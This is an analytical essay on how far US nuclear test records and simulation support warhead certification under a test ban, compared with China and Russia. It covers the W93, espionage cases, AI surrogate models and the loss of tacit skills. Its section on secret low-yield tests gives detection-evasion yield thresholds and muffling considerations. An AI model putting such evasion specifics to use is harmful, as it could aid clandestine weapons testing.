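The margin has fallen by only a quarter, but the ratio of margin to uncertainty has halved because the uncertainty also grew. In the worst case designers consider credible, the original primary delivers 95 units when the secondary needs 83, a surplus of 12. The altered primary delivers 87 when the secondary needs 84, a surplus of 3, so it would probably still work. The laboratory could raise the margin, for example by replacing the boost gas more often, or run experiments to reduce the uncertainty.

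The National Academies called the method "sound and valuable" but found that the laboratories had not agreed on what counts as the uncertainty. If errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 16 percent chance that the true value is worse than the estimate by more than one standard deviation, and about a 2 percent chance that it is worse by more than two. For a warhead with a margin of 20 and a standard deviation of 8, the ratio of margin to uncertainty is 2.5 if a laboratory uses one standard deviation as the uncertainty, but 1.25 if it uses two.

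A ratio also doesn't show what kind of doubt it reflects. If loose manufacturing makes one warhead in ten fail, a commander who aims two at the same target can be 99 percent sure that at least one will work. But if all the warheads are practically identical and designers are 90 percent sure they have the physics right, either all of them work or all of them fail, so a second warhead doesn't raise the odds above 90 percent. A mistake in a weapon code creates this second kind of doubt, which inspecting more warheads will not reduce.

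The committee also found that the laboratories had not yet identified all the critical stages and relied on experienced designers to judge how large an error was credible. The laboratories still used the method widely in 2025, according to R&D World. It helps them compare repairs consistently and decide which experiments are worth funding, but it cannot account for a process that nobody has thought of.

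### What the laboratories learned without testing

Since 1992, scientists have replaced some of the guesswork with physics. The best-known case is a problem called energy balance. In the testing years, measurements from some explosions did not fit the designers' account of where the energy had gone, so the designers adjusted their codes to compensate. Livermore says its scientists have since resolved the discrepancy, but the explanation is secret.

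The Department of Energy's award citation *Omar Hurricane, 2009* credits a Livermore physicist with advancing the understanding of a "longstanding nuclear weapons physics anomaly", which is slightly less than solving it. Three years later, the National Research Council still listed energy balance among the problems the National Ignition Facility would help with.

If Livermore is right, this is the clearest example of new knowledge coming from old test records. Only the tests revealed the discrepancy, and many more tests failed to explain it. A country that had never recorded it would not have known to look for an explanation.

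The National Ignition Facility is a less encouraging example. Livermore's simulations had predicted that its laser would ignite a fusion target, meaning that fusion would heat the surrounding fuel enough for the reaction to spread. When the National Research Council's committee reviewed the project, scientists hoped to achieve ignition within two years. They succeeded about a decade late, on 5 December 2022, when 2.05 million joules of laser light produced 3.15 million joules of fusion energy.

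Laser fusion researchers fired repeated shots, compared the results with their codes and changed the targets. They could correct their mistakes because no treaty forbids laser shots. A weapon designer who made a similar mistake under a test ban might never find out. The comparison makes weapon codes look a little less reliable than they are, because the early fusion targets had no archive of similar experiments. But a warhead far from any tested design would also lack one.

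Now that the National Ignition Facility can achieve ignition, it can produce measurements that designers in the testing era never had. In April 2025 it carried out its first experiment with weapons-grade plutonium, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *2025 Director’s Institutional Operational Excellence Award*.

Computing power has grown more than anything else in the programme. Sandia's 1997 machine could perform just over a trillion operations a second. El Capitan, Livermore's current machine, reached about 1.7 quintillion in November 2024, more than a million times as many. Designers can use this speed to divide a simulated device into smaller cells and to repeat a calculation with many different inputs. Smaller cells remove one source of error in setting the model's adjustable parameters, but a faster computer cannot correct for a physical process that the equations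 leave out.

### The tested design range

For warheads that closely resemble tested ones, test records and simulation have worked well enough that officials have personally vouched for the results for three decades. New designs are harder. The National Research Council concluded that under a test ban, no nuclear power can deploy new weapons "with confidence" unless their designs fall within the range it has already tested. Russia and China could probably also modify their warheads without testing, within the narrower or different ranges that their own tests cover.

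How far simulation can extend old test records depends on how much confidence a government demands. The designers of the untested Hiroshima bomb predicted its yield only to within a factor of two. A government that accepts such an error can go well beyond the designs it has tested, except with a light missile warhead whose primary is only just strong enough to ignite the secondary.

American officials distinguish three ways of renewing a warhead's nuclear parts. In refurbishment, engineers keep the parts or replace them with nearly identical ones. In reuse, they take the core or the secondary from a different warhead that was once in service. In replacement, they make parts based on tested designs but not identical to them. In 2002 a National Academies report warned against almost any change to the nuclear parts. Ten years later the National Research Council thought both reuse and replacement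 could be credible, depending on the case.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Warheads* (2007) describes the view that accumulating changes would make the link between rebuilt warheads and the tested originals "increasingly tenuous", until only a nuclear test could restore confidence. The National Research Council replied that ageing starts over when a warhead is rebuilt, and that any given warhead is deliberately changed only once every few decades. This answers the concern about ageing better than the concern about the changes themselves. If each rebuilt warhead becomes the starting point for the next, small changes can still add up to a large difference from the design that was originally tested.

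The National Academies' *QMU and the RRW Program* found that a new warhead would have to be "close" to tested designs before anyone could certify it, and that the laboratories had no accepted way to measure closeness. A design that lies between two successfully tested ones is much safer to rely on than one that lies beyond them. A change that moves a warhead away from failure is also safer than an equal change towards it.

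A single change can improve a weapon in one way and worsen it in another. Extra plutonium makes a primary stronger, but it may also make a nuclear explosion more likely if an accident sets off the high explosive at one point. The committee wanted each important ratio in a new design to be above about 3.

### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

The Reliable Replacement Warhead was the first serious attempt to design a new warhead under these rules. Existing American missile warheads have fairly thin margins because the armed forces wanted as much yield as possible from as little weight as possible. They relaxed this requirement for the new warhead, so Livermore's designers could start from tested devices and design a stronger primary, much as France had with its robust charge.

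NNSA chose Livermore's proposal in March 2007. The physicist David Hafemeister called it the more cautious of two designs because Livermore had tested it, while the Los Alamos design was more creative but untested. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Reliable Replacement Warhead Is a Symptom, Not the Solution*, the primary came from SKUA-9, a device the United States had tested thoroughly but never turned into a weapon.

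China and France used their last tests to complete the warheads they wanted. After a thousand tests, the United States also has designs that worked but were never deployed, and its designers can return to them when requirements change.

Even so, the JASON scientists who reviewed the design in 2007 did not think it was ready. FAS took their review as a warning that computer models could not yet give enough confidence in the complete warhead, and that nobody fully understood how cheaper manufacturing would affect its performance. NNSA's *Independent Scientific Review Confirms Technical Approach to RRW* presented the review as good news because it left open whether the warhead could be certified without a test after more experiments and outside checking. The two accounts differ mainly in tone, and both imply that the work was unfinished.

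FAS also questioned the need for a replacement. It put confidence in the existing warheads at 98 or 99 percent, so a new warhead that had never been exploded as a complete weapon would need very high confidence just to equal them. Congress refused to fund the warhead for 2008 and the Obama administration cancelled it the following year, so the laboratories never had to show that they could certify it.

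### The W93

The W93, a warhead for American submarines, is now the main test of how far the archive can support a new warhead. The Department of Energy (2024) classes it as a "warhead acquisition", a category for weapons that meet a need existing warheads cannot, but that rest on tested designs and require no new nuclear test. The W93 was the only weapon in the category at the time. NNSA (2023) says that all the W93's key nuclear components will be based on designs that are in service or that the United States has tested.

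Officials have not said publicly which test they mean. The Exchange Monitor reported that Charles Verdon, then in charge of NNSA's warhead programmes, said the design was based on a device exploded underground in Nevada. Physics Today's *Take your pick* (2020) described the nuclear package as borrowed from an existing weapon. Both accounts can be true, but a package from a warhead in service would be a safer choice than a device that, like SKUA-9, had only been an experiment.

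The rest of the weapon is mostly new, including the cone-shaped body that carries it back through the atmosphere. Engineers can still test those parts, so the harder question is about the materials in the nuclear package. Spivey (2025) writes in *Full ahead for the W93*, a Los Alamos magazine article, that the laboratory is updating the tested nuclear components with modern manufacturing techniques and advanced materials. Each update makes the weapon slightly different from the device that was exploded, and the JASON reviewers had worried about similar changes in 2007.

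The Navy expects the first W93s in the mid-2030s. Seapower Magazine's *Navy W93 Mk7 Program Enters New Phase of Development* (2026) reports that the programme moved into engineering and manufacturing development this year, earlier than planned. This shows that the Navy and NNSA are confident enough to spend money on production, but it is weak evidence about the physics, since the laboratories still have to certify the warhead.

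Holum predicted that American designers could only validate what they had done before, which now looks slightly too strict. They can propose a warhead that no one has built, as long as its nuclear package resembles one that has been exploded. Acton's claim that the United States could design new warheads from old data is true in this limited sense. No state is publicly known to have deployed a two-stage weapon outside its tested range since 1996, so nobody outside the laboratories can say how far simulation could be trusted beyond that range.

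### AI models at the weapon laboratories

Scientists at the laboratories also use AI models to approximate their simulation codes. A detailed simulation can occupy a supercomputer for days, so designers cannot run one for every combination of uncertain inputs. In 2008 the National Academies described sampling so many inputs as an unsolved problem. A neural network trained on thousands of finished simulations can estimate the result of another almost instantly, so such sampling takes much less computing time.

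The best public result is a prediction from fusion research. Days before the successful shot of December 2022, Livermore scientists used an AI-driven model to estimate the chance of ignition at more than 70 percent, according to insideHPC's *National Ignition Facility*. They had trained the model on simulations and corrected it with measurements from earlier shots. One success at those odds doesn't prove that such forecasts are reliable.

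The correction from earlier shots was essential because a neural network trained on a code's output reproduces the code's errors. Livermore could use shots from the previous months on very similar targets, but the latest test data available for correcting predictions about a complete nuclear weapon date from 1992.

AI has also helped with parts that engineers can test freely. In June 2026, NNSA (2026) announced Aires Tide, an experimental flight test vehicle that its engineers developed with AI, supercomputers and 3D printing. NNSA says they got from design to flight testing much faster and at lower cost. The flight would have revealed any design errors caused by the AI.

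Other announcements concern equipment. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer that all three weapon laboratories can use. NNSA said it worked with Amazon to open a cloud system for secret weapons data in June 2026. A few weeks later it presented plans for two more supercomputers at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which will run on Nvidia hardware. Outsiders can hardly judge what any of this has added to the weapon calculations, because the codes and the test data are classified.

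AI models could also help with the archive, since they are well suited to the slow work of searching scanned notebooks for designs similar to a given warhead. But in 2009 the National Academy of Sciences found that the laboratories had no formal system for marking errors in old records and filed corrections next to the originals. It feared that scientists would have to discover the same errors twice, or would miss them the second time. An AI model trained on the uncorrected pages would learn the errors along with the accurate data.

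## Whether rivals can replicate, copy or do without the data

Simulation keeps the American test records useful, but they preserve the American lead only if rivals cannot get something as good. People who call the records impossible to replicate may mean that nobody can produce such data again while the ban holds, that nobody can copy the American files, or that nothing else would serve a designer as well. All three claims are partly true. How much they matter depends on how much data a rival needs, and China, which conducted 45 tests, is the best case for judging that.

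### What China achieved with 45 tests

Thomas Reed's *The Chinese nuclear tests, 1964–1996* (2008) is the fullest public account. Reed, a former weapon designer and Secretary of the US Air Force, relies largely on Danny Stillman, an intelligence director at Los Alamos whom Chinese officials allowed to tour their weapon laboratories and test site in 1990.

China exploded a full two-stage bomb in June 1967, 32 months after its first nuclear test. The same step took Britain 62 months, the Soviet Union 75, the United States 86 and France 103. China carried out only four tests before its first two-stage experiment, in December 1966, while the United States and the Soviet Union had needed dozens.

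A latecomer has an easier task because it knows that the weapon can be built. Reed believes that Yu Min also had help from foreign intelligence, traces of other countries' tests, and a huge library of Western publications. He adds that Klaus Fuchs, who had spied on Los Alamos for the Soviet Union, tutored a leader of the Chinese programme in 1959. The evidence for this tutoring is thin, since it rests mainly on an American official's memory of something he had read.

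Chinese scientists also measured their tests well, with instruments that Reed rates as at least equal to American ones. One was a camera that used neutrons to picture the burning boost gas from two directions. Their computers were much worse than American ones. In 1990 they had only one machine that could run two-dimensional calculations, and designers in Beijing had to travel 1,300 kilometres to use it. They could predict little about a test beforehand, so they had strong reason to learn as much as possible from each explosion.

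Reed lists 46 Chinese devices and marks eight as failures or possible failures. He apparently counts separately two that China set off together in June 1996. In one of the eight cases, the parachute didn't open. Four of the eight were attempts at a neutron bomb between 1982 and 1984, before a fifth attempt succeeded.

Several Chinese sources told Reed that they had finished developing the stockpile by September 1992 and that the remaining tests concerned engineering, safety and reliability. Ray and Kulacki both link the last tests to light warheads for mobile missiles. The two accounts may describe the same work, because the switch to insensitive explosive required new primaries.

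The quality of China's warheads is harder to judge. Reed concludes that China reached "parity with the West", but his evidence concerns speed, instruments and yields more than finished weapons. By contrast, the U.S. *Intelligence Community Damage Assessment of China's Acquisition of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Information*, issued in April 1999, found "significant deficiencies" in the programme. It also judged that China had long been able to put several warheads on its largest missile, which China has since done.

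Weight is a rough way to compare Chinese and American warheads. The Congressional Research Service's *China* cites reports that the warhead of the DF-31, China's first mobile missile able to reach parts of the United States, weighs about 700 kilograms. The W88, an American submarine warhead with a yield of about 500 kilotons, probably weighs half that or less. Both weights are outsiders' estimates, but they suggest that when China stopped testing, its warhead was heavier than the best American one.

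That may not have troubled Chinese planners. The physicist Richard Garwin, in *Why China Won't Build U.S. Warheads*, argues that China would not have built the W88 even with every detail of its design. The W88 fits into a slender cone that keeps it accurate as it falls through the wind, which matters for destroying missile silos. China wanted missiles that could survive an attack and hit cities in return, and Garwin thought its own technology was "perfectly adequate" for that. So 45 tests were enough for the arsenal China wanted.

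### What one more test is worth

Kulacki's argument that each further test teaches less than the one before can be put in numbers. Suppose that a country's knowledge grows with the natural logarithm of the number of tests it has carried out:

knowledge = ln(number of tests)

On this curve, every doubling of the number of tests adds the same amount of knowledge. One more test adds about 1 divided by the number already done, so 1/45 for China and 1/1,030 for the United States.

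| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Tests so far | 45 | 1,030 |
| Knowledge on the curve | 3.81 | 6.94 |
| Gain from one more test | 0.022 | 0.00097 |
| Gain from ten more tests | 0.20 | 0.0097 |

China would learn nearly 23 times as much from its next test as the United States would from its own, which is the simplest argument against resuming tests. But on the same curve, China would catch up slowly. If both countries carried out ten more tests, the gap between them would shrink from 3.13 to 2.94, or by about 6 percent. China would need 985 more tests to match the present American total. Acton expects a return to full-scale testing to "level the playing field", but on these figures that claim is too strong.

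The curve is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how knowledge of weapons grows with testing, and a different curve would give a different ratio. Which tests a country has run matters more than how many. Designers can learn more from a first successful test of a boosted primary than from twenty explosions meant to show how radiation affects military equipment, but the formula gives every test equal weight.

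It also assumes that each new test would yield the same kind of data as earlier ones, which could understate what Americans would learn. No test before 1992 involved a plutonium core that had aged for forty years, so they might learn something from exploding one now that they could not have learned from the thousand earlier tests.

A state needs far fewer tests to develop a particular weapon than the curve implies. The National Research Council judged that Russia or China would need several tests of more than a kiloton to deploy a new type of strategic weapon outside its tested design range. A state that wants one new warhead doesn't need 985 tests, but the ban prohibits even the few specific tests it does need.

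### Stolen designs

A rival might also steal test results instead of running its own tests. In May 1999 a US House of Representatives committee chaired by Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88. The suspicion about the W88 arose from a secret 1988 Chinese document that someone gave the CIA in 1995. The CIA later concluded that Chinese intelligence had sent that person, for reasons that remain unclear.

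The committee based its case partly on the claim that 45 tests were too few for China to have developed advanced warheads on its own. In its reply, *Sensational Lies* (1999), the Chinese government said this claim was racially discriminatory and failed to appreciate Chinese scientists. The committee's inference is weak because China developed a two-stage bomb with very few tests about a decade before the alleged thefts began.

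China's work on a neutron bomb suggests that stealing design information may save a rival little effort. According to the Cox committee, China stole such information on an American neutron warhead, the W70, in the late 1970s. China's next four attempts at a neutron bomb failed. If the committee is right about the theft, either the stolen information was incomplete or Chinese designers could not make it work without tests of their own.

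The committee also named three American computer codes that it said China had acquired. *Sensational Lies* replied that these were standard programs for nuclear reactor work and that China had received one of them free from the International Atomic Energy Agency in the early 1980s. The Chinese government was right on this point. The three are not weapon codes, and engineers all over the world use them. The committee was more convincing when it said that China would want real American weapon codes, because China's own few tests gave it little to build codes from.

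The intelligence agencies were more careful, finding that espionage had "probably accelerated" the development of future Chinese weapons by letting designers concentrate on promising approaches and avoid dead ends. They could not tell how much China owed to spying and how much to its own work, open publications or talks with foreign scientists. A panel of outside experts under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Introductory Note from the Review Panel*. Even John Spratt, a member of the Cox committee, had objected to its opening charge as too sweeping, as he explained in the Arms Control Association's *Keep the Facts of the Cox Report in Perspective*.

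Much of the value of a large test archive lies in knowing which approaches fail, and a spy can pass that knowledge on in a few pages. But a country that steals it still has to test the weapon it builds. Garwin quotes Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, who wrote that no nation would stockpile a device "based on another nation's computer codes". Garwin adds that even American designers would put little trust in a boosted primary that had never been tested at full yield. He therefore thought the best response to the spying was to ratify the test ban.

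He had long supported the ban, but the reasoning is sound, though it applies best to secrets stolen after 1996. The W88 information is thought to have leaked between 1984 and 1988, so China had at least eight years in which it could lawfully test whatever it learned.

### The Los Alamos tapes

The investigation of the W88 leak led the FBI to Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist who worked on weapon codes at Los Alamos. He was never charged with espionage, but the FBI discovered that he had copied a huge quantity of weapon files onto portable tapes, most of them in 1993 and 1994.

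In *Statement for the Record*, Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh (2000) said the files on the tapes came to the equivalent of 400,000 pages and took Lee nearly 40 hours over 70 days to move. The files included weapon codes, the exact dimensions of American warheads, and nuclear test data. A tape from 1997 held newer test data, which Reno and Freeh said would have made the earlier files much more useful. A Los Alamos expert testified that someone who knew how to use the material could "change the global strategic balance".

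Lee's defenders disagreed. NNBW's *Another twist in nuclear secrets case* reports that one scientist said "99 percent" of the material was available anywhere. In his memoir, *My Country Versus Me*, Lee called the codes old and badly flawed, and said he had downloaded them as part of his job. Reno and Freeh answered that the defence's experts had not examined the tapes. They also say that the files were classified, while the Congressional Research Service says that they were not at the time.

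Lee pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts in September 2000, after nine months in jail. The judge apologised to him for how the government had held him, according to ABC News' *Wen Ho Lee Freed After Guilty Plea*. The FBI found no direct evidence that he had given classified information to a foreign government, though it had not recovered all the tapes.

The case therefore doesn't establish what China obtained, but it does show that one employee could carry away much of what Los Alamos knew. It also shows a gap in Agnew's argument, which covered only codes. A stolen code contains adjustments that suit American warheads and may mislead anyone who applies it to a different one. A country that also stole the measurements could check its own codes against American tests and correct them, much as American designers do. The measurements would not have been public, even if 99 percent of the files were.

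A rival that copied American test records would still find them hard to use. American scientists have struggled to interpret their own old records, and a foreign laboratory would have no retired colleagues to ask about them.

### What an ally receives

Britain got the same kind of information lawfully and with much more help. Under the 1958 agreement, the United States shares both weapon designs and test results with Britain. American law allowed this only with an ally that had already made substantial progress by itself, and Britain had exploded its own two-stage bombs in 1957 and 1958. British engineers soon began making a version of the American Mark 28 warhead, which they had to adapt to British materials and methods.

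British and American designers then spent three decades testing together in Nevada. They could ask each other why a part had a certain shape or what had gone wrong in an earlier version. Tacit knowledge is the specialists' term for skill and judgement that documents do not fully convey, and people acquire it mostly by working with those who have it. According to the National Research Council, Britain's warhead laboratory still works closely with the American ones.

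Britain can therefore draw on far more experience than its own 45 tests provided, which shows that an owner can share its test archive if it chooses. Secrecy and the need for expert help keep rivals from using the American archive, and neither depends on the test ban.

Other states may have shared weapons information too. Reed says that China gave Pakistan the blueprints of a simple bomb that China had first tested in 1966, and that China apparently exploded a Pakistani version at Lop Nur in May 1990. Reed's list calls that test "probable". If the test took place, Pakistan wanted its version tested even though it had the blueprints of a proven design.

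A more serious threat to the lock-in claim is that Russia could share the records of its 715 tests with China. The test ban prohibits explosions but not exchanges of old data, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't stop nuclear powers from giving each other information. When China stopped testing in 1996, some people speculated that it had received test data from Russia or France, according to the Congressional Research Service. No public evidence confirms this. But Russian data could narrow the gap between China and the United States more than any plausible series of secret tests, and seismic stations couldn't detect the transfer.

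### Small tests in secret

The ban keeps rivals from producing comparable data again, so a state willing to break it can produce some. The smallest nuclear tests are practically impossible to detect from a distance. In American usage, "hydronuclear" referred only to tests with yields below 2 kilograms of TNT, while the Russian definition goes up to 100 kilograms.

How useful such tests are to a country depends on its experience with them. The United States ran 46 from 1958 to 1961, only to study safety, and the largest released less energy than a hundredth of a pound of explosive. Soviet scientists ran about 90 up to 1990 and also used them to study how plutonium and uranium behave at extreme pressures and temperatures. Because of that experience, the National Research Council saw some benefit in them for Russia, but it was unsure about China, which apparently had no such experience.

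A Chinese official told two committee members that China did not conduct hydronuclear tests, but Reed reports that China conducted them for France at Lop Nur during the 1990s. He doesn't say how he knows. If he is right, Chinese scientists have more practice than the committee assumed.

Larger tests teach more and are harder to hide. The committee set out in a table what states could plausibly achieve at each yield. This is a shortened version, in which an experienced state can also do everything open to an inexperienced one:

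| Yield | Chance of hiding it | State with little test experience | State with much test experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical, allowed) | Not applicable | Develop a simple, bulky fission bomb | Gain limited insights into boosted weapons |
| Below 1 ton | Likely to stay hidden | Practise weapon physics experiments | Check safety, some unboosted designs and some problems with codes |
| 1 to 100 tons | May stay hidden, depending on the place | Check safety and work on unboosted designs | Develop low-yield weapons |
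| 100 tons to 1 kiloton | Likely to be detected unless muffled | Improve implosion designs | Prove compact weapons of up to 1 kiloton and check some codes |
| 1 to 10 kilotons | Unlikely to stay hidden | Begin work on low-yield boosted weapons | Develop low-yield boosted weapons and fully test some two-stage ones |
| Above 10 kilotons | Impossible to hide | Eventually develop full two-stage weapons | Develop new kinds of two-stage weapons |

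Russia clearly belongs in the last column. China is a less clear case, since the committee credited it with less experience. In either case, the table supports Schneider's point that secret tests help most with small weapons. By the Hoover Institution's reading of the study, even tests of 1 to 100 tons would let the United States, Russia or China partly check their codes and modernise their arsenals. If China did conduct the test of June 2020 that American officials allege, at a yield of some hundreds of tons, it could have learned more than it would from those smaller tests.

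Designers rarely learn enough from a single explosion, and each further test adds to the risk of discovery. The committee calculated that a government 90 percent confident of hiding one test can be only 81 percent confident of hiding two (0.9 × 0.9) and 73 percent confident of hiding three. For seven tests, the number China ran after June 1993, confidence falls to 48 percent.

This calculation assumes that each test carries the same risk of detection and that one result doesn't affect the next. But the main uncertainty may be whether the muffling works. If so, a tester who hid the first explosion would have good reason to expect to hide the second, and the chance of hiding a whole series would be higher than the calculation suggests.

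The tester can also reduce the chance of detection by using smaller explosions, but would learn less from them. In regions where the rock carries seismic waves well, the monitoring network should detect nine out of ten unmuffled explosions of 90 tons. For the network to miss nine out of ten, the tester would have to reduce the yield to about 35 tons.

Some governments might risk a single test. The committee mentions a nuclear power that wants to confirm that it has fixed a faulty warhead, and a new nuclear state that wants to know whether its first implosion bomb works. The chance of escaping detection falls over a long series of tests, but that does not deter a government that needs only one.

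### Lasers and other substitutes

All the established nuclear powers also study parts of a nuclear explosion in laboratories, as the treaty allows. China has done so for decades. Stillman saw the complex near Mianyang, in Sichuan, from which China runs its nuclear weapon programme. Scientists there set off high explosive around heavy metals inside steel spheres, X-rayed the implosions and filmed them at millions of frames per second. A reactor at a site in the mountains imitated the burst of radiation from a bomb.

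China's work on laser fusion is almost as old as its bomb. *Sensational Lies* says Chinese scientists proposed the idea in 1964 and observed the first neutrons from laser experiments in 1973. Yu Min's group later suggested shining the laser into a small metal cylinder, whose walls then give off X-rays that squeeze the fuel. This resembles how a primary drives a secondary.

Some of the knowledge came from abroad. The American physicist Peter Lee admitted in 1997 that he had told Chinese scientists about such experiments in 1985, when the information was secret. The US government declassified it in 1993. *Sensational Lies* maintains that Chinese scientists had the idea independently, but in either case the American monopoly on the method was short.

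China completed the Shenguang-III laser at Mianyang in 2015. It delivers about 180,000 joules, less than a tenth as much as the National Ignition Facility in California. Satellite photographs published in January 2025 showed a far larger site under construction in Mianyang, with four long arms that could hold lasers around a central hall. Decker Eveleth, an American analyst, estimated that the hall would be about 50 percent larger than the one at the National Ignition Facility. A larger building doesn't guarantee a laser that works well, and the National Ignition Facility itself took years to achieve ignition.

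France has used a large laser, the Laser Mégajoule near Bordeaux, since 2014. France and Britain share a centre in Burgundy for X-raying implosions. Russia's large laser is still unfinished, but the National Research Council found that Russia's two weapon laboratories were running a programme much like American stockpile stewardship.

None of these machines can produce the data that test crews recorded in Nevada. The American shot that first achieved ignition released fusion energy equivalent to about three quarters of a kilogram of TNT. A one-kiloton test releases more than a million times as much energy.

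The experiments also examine the stages of an explosion separately. Garwin says high-explosive implosion experiments are irrelevant to the secondary, because the secondary's compression is too fast and violent. Lasers can imitate some of that compression on a tiny target, but without a fission primary to drive it. No laboratory reproduces the transfer of energy from a real primary to a real secondary.

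Laboratory experiments can measure some of the physics that designers once had to infer from explosions, such as how a material behaves under pressure. Much of the progress in computing methods is also openly available. Garwin points out that weapon designers in both countries benefit from published work in astrophysics and fusion, including work from Germany and Japan, which have no nuclear weapons.

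Better laboratory data help most when designers have many old explosions to check them against. If a new measurement changes how a code models plutonium, American scientists can check whether the revised code still matches the results from hundreds of different devices. A new laser at Mianyang could improve the codes China uses for its existing warheads. But to check calculations for a new two-stage design against complete explosions of their own, Chinese designers have only those carried out between 1966 and 1996.

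## Whether the lead has kept its value since 1992

A lead in test data can lose its value even if rivals cannot copy it, because warheads and the people who understand them age, and a better warhead may matter less than the missile that carries it.

### Skill that nobody wrote down

In 1943 the physicist Eugene Wigner advised his friend Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos, because he thought designing an atomic bomb was too simple a job. The laboratory eventually employed several thousand people, many of them working on engineering problems that were harder than the physicists had expected. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi told this story in The Independent to introduce an argument they had made at length in a 1995 academic journal article, which MacKenzie (1996) reprinted in *Knowing Machines*.

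MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that weapon design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, which lasts only as long as people practise it and teach it to others. If states stopped designing and building nuclear weapons for about two generations, later designers might have to reinvent them even if they had the old drawings. MacKenzie and Spinardi called this "uninvention", and they thought a test ban could accidentally cause some of it.

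Their main evidence came from interviews with nearly fifty current and former laboratory staff, most of them at Los Alamos and Livermore. A new designer with the right training in physics took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to learn the job fully. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the country in the late 1980s, down from a peak of eighty. Another had tried to write a secret textbook of weapon design but gave up because the subject was "too dynamic".

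The factories relied on judgement too. For one cruise missile warhead, workers had to strip all the oxide from a metal surface before bonding another layer to it, and no instrument was as good as the human eye at spotting the slightly hazy shine of clean metal. Livermore's designers also had to decide whether nicks and scratches mattered, and handled 150 to 200 reports of such flaws a month for each type of weapon.

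MacKenzie and Spinardi also studied attempts to copy the American plutonium bomb of 1945. The spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a detailed diagram and description, but Soviet engineers still needed four years, slightly longer than the original project. Britain had former members of the Los Alamos team, who wrote a manual from memory. It first planned for fewer than 400 staff for all atomic research, including reactors. By 1952 more than 1,000 people were working on the weapon alone. They had changed the design twice and were filling gaps between the explosive blocks with adhesive tape.

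The two sociologists acknowledged a weakness in their interviews. Designers who say that nobody can replace their judgement are defending their own jobs, and some of the testimony came out of the campaign against a test ban. The historical evidence is also mixed. Every nuclear power known to have tested by 1995 seems to have succeeded with its first explosion, usually without help from experienced designers. But North Korea's first test, in 2006, fell well short of its planned yield. The countries that succeeded knew that a bomb was possible, and their engineers could learn part of the craft from nuclear power and conventional explosives. American designers also worked on light warheads, which leave less room for error than heavy ones.

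The American pause in nuclear testing has lasted 34 years, more than half of the two generations MacKenzie and Spinardi had in mind. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that a state would have to dismantle a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and beliefs to make disarmament hard to reverse. The United States has stopped the explosions but kept nearly all of that system running. Its designers have lost something narrower, the experience of predicting a full nuclear explosion and learning from the test that they were wrong.

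### Designers who have never seen a test

That experience can matter even after a short pause in testing. During the moratorium of 1958 to 1961, designers came to rely more on their computer programs. One of them told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people started to believe their calculations, and that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". After testing resumed, an underground explosion showed that designers had badly underestimated how much an ageing weapon was weakened by the decay of tritium, one of the gases used for boosting. The result cast doubt on many weapons in the stockpile.

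The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who began studying Livermore's scientists in 1987, found that nuclear tests also trained and ranked designers. One designer told him that perhaps one in twenty proposed ideas got a place on the test schedule. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson reports that stewardship has given Livermore new forms of apprenticeship and new ways to decide whose judgement counts.

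In the 1980s, Livermore's managers insisted that they could not vouch for ageing weapons without tests. At a meeting with Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary in May 1993, one of the laboratory directors offered to keep the stockpile reliable without tests, for the same money. Within a decade, Livermore's staff had also come to believe that this was possible.

Agreement among designers is weak evidence that they are right, since no nuclear test can now prove them wrong. In 1995 a senior designer told Gusterson that novices who rely on a code are like drunk drivers who feel sure they are driving well.

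The laboratories have had trouble keeping people, but the test ban may not be the main reason. In 2005 Linton Brooks, who then headed NNSA, called weapon designers an endangered species, according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*. In 2011 Gusterson judged morale at Los Alamos to be the worst in its history and, according to *Structure, not scientists to blame for Los Alamos failings*, blamed policy decisions and poor management. The National Academy of Sciences had concluded in 2002 that the lack of new weapons to develop deterred recruits more than the lack of tests did. If so, a project like the W93 may help preserve skills.

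The same committee expected experts without test experience to take over gradually. It did not think this "need pose a fundamental problem", because the new experts would have the archive, better codes and better experiments. A designer who was 30 at the last American test is now 64, so most of that handover has already happened.

Russian laboratories are also losing designers with test experience. In *A Farewell to Particles*, the physicist Kosyakov (2023) draws on twenty years of weapons work at Sarov, Russia's counterpart to Los Alamos, and says that weapon design contains "an element of art" that people can learn only by taking a device from the first scheme to a nuclear test. He thinks scientists do their creative work between about 30 and 45. A designer who was 30 at the last Soviet test, in 1990, turned 45 in 2005.

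Kosyakov thinks that knowledge of weapon physics has stayed frozen in both countries since then, which sounds like Holum's promise to the Senate. But he says that by the end both sides had examined every design worth considering and knew everything fundamental about each other's work, so he doesn't think the Americans were far ahead at that point. He would like the nuclear powers to test some of their old warheads again under international control, exploding certain types three times a century.

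His essay is partly a memoir and full of sweeping opinions, and he left weapons work in 1991. Still, his account of weapons design is close to what American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi, and it suggests that the lead over Russia was never large.

The retirement of experienced American designers does not necessarily shrink the American lead, because Russian and Chinese designers retire too. As all of them leave, the advantage probably shifts from the state with the most experienced designers to the state with the best records and codes. This shift is not bad for the United States, provided that its records still describe its warheads.

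### Fogbank

Warheads can come to differ from the tested originals because nobody remembers how to make a part. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. A plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made it until 1989 and later dismantled the production line. NNSA then decided to refurbish the W76 and needed more Fogbank. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that NNSA had kept few records of the process and that almost everyone who knew it had retired or left. Relearning it cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the refurbishment by at least a year.

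Los Alamos described the technical problem in its weapons journal the same year. Engineers had rebuilt the old process as faithfully as they could, but the product was not good enough. They eventually found that the finished Fogbank needed an impurity from the original raw material, and that modern cleaning removed it. The workers of the 1980s had not known that the impurity mattered.

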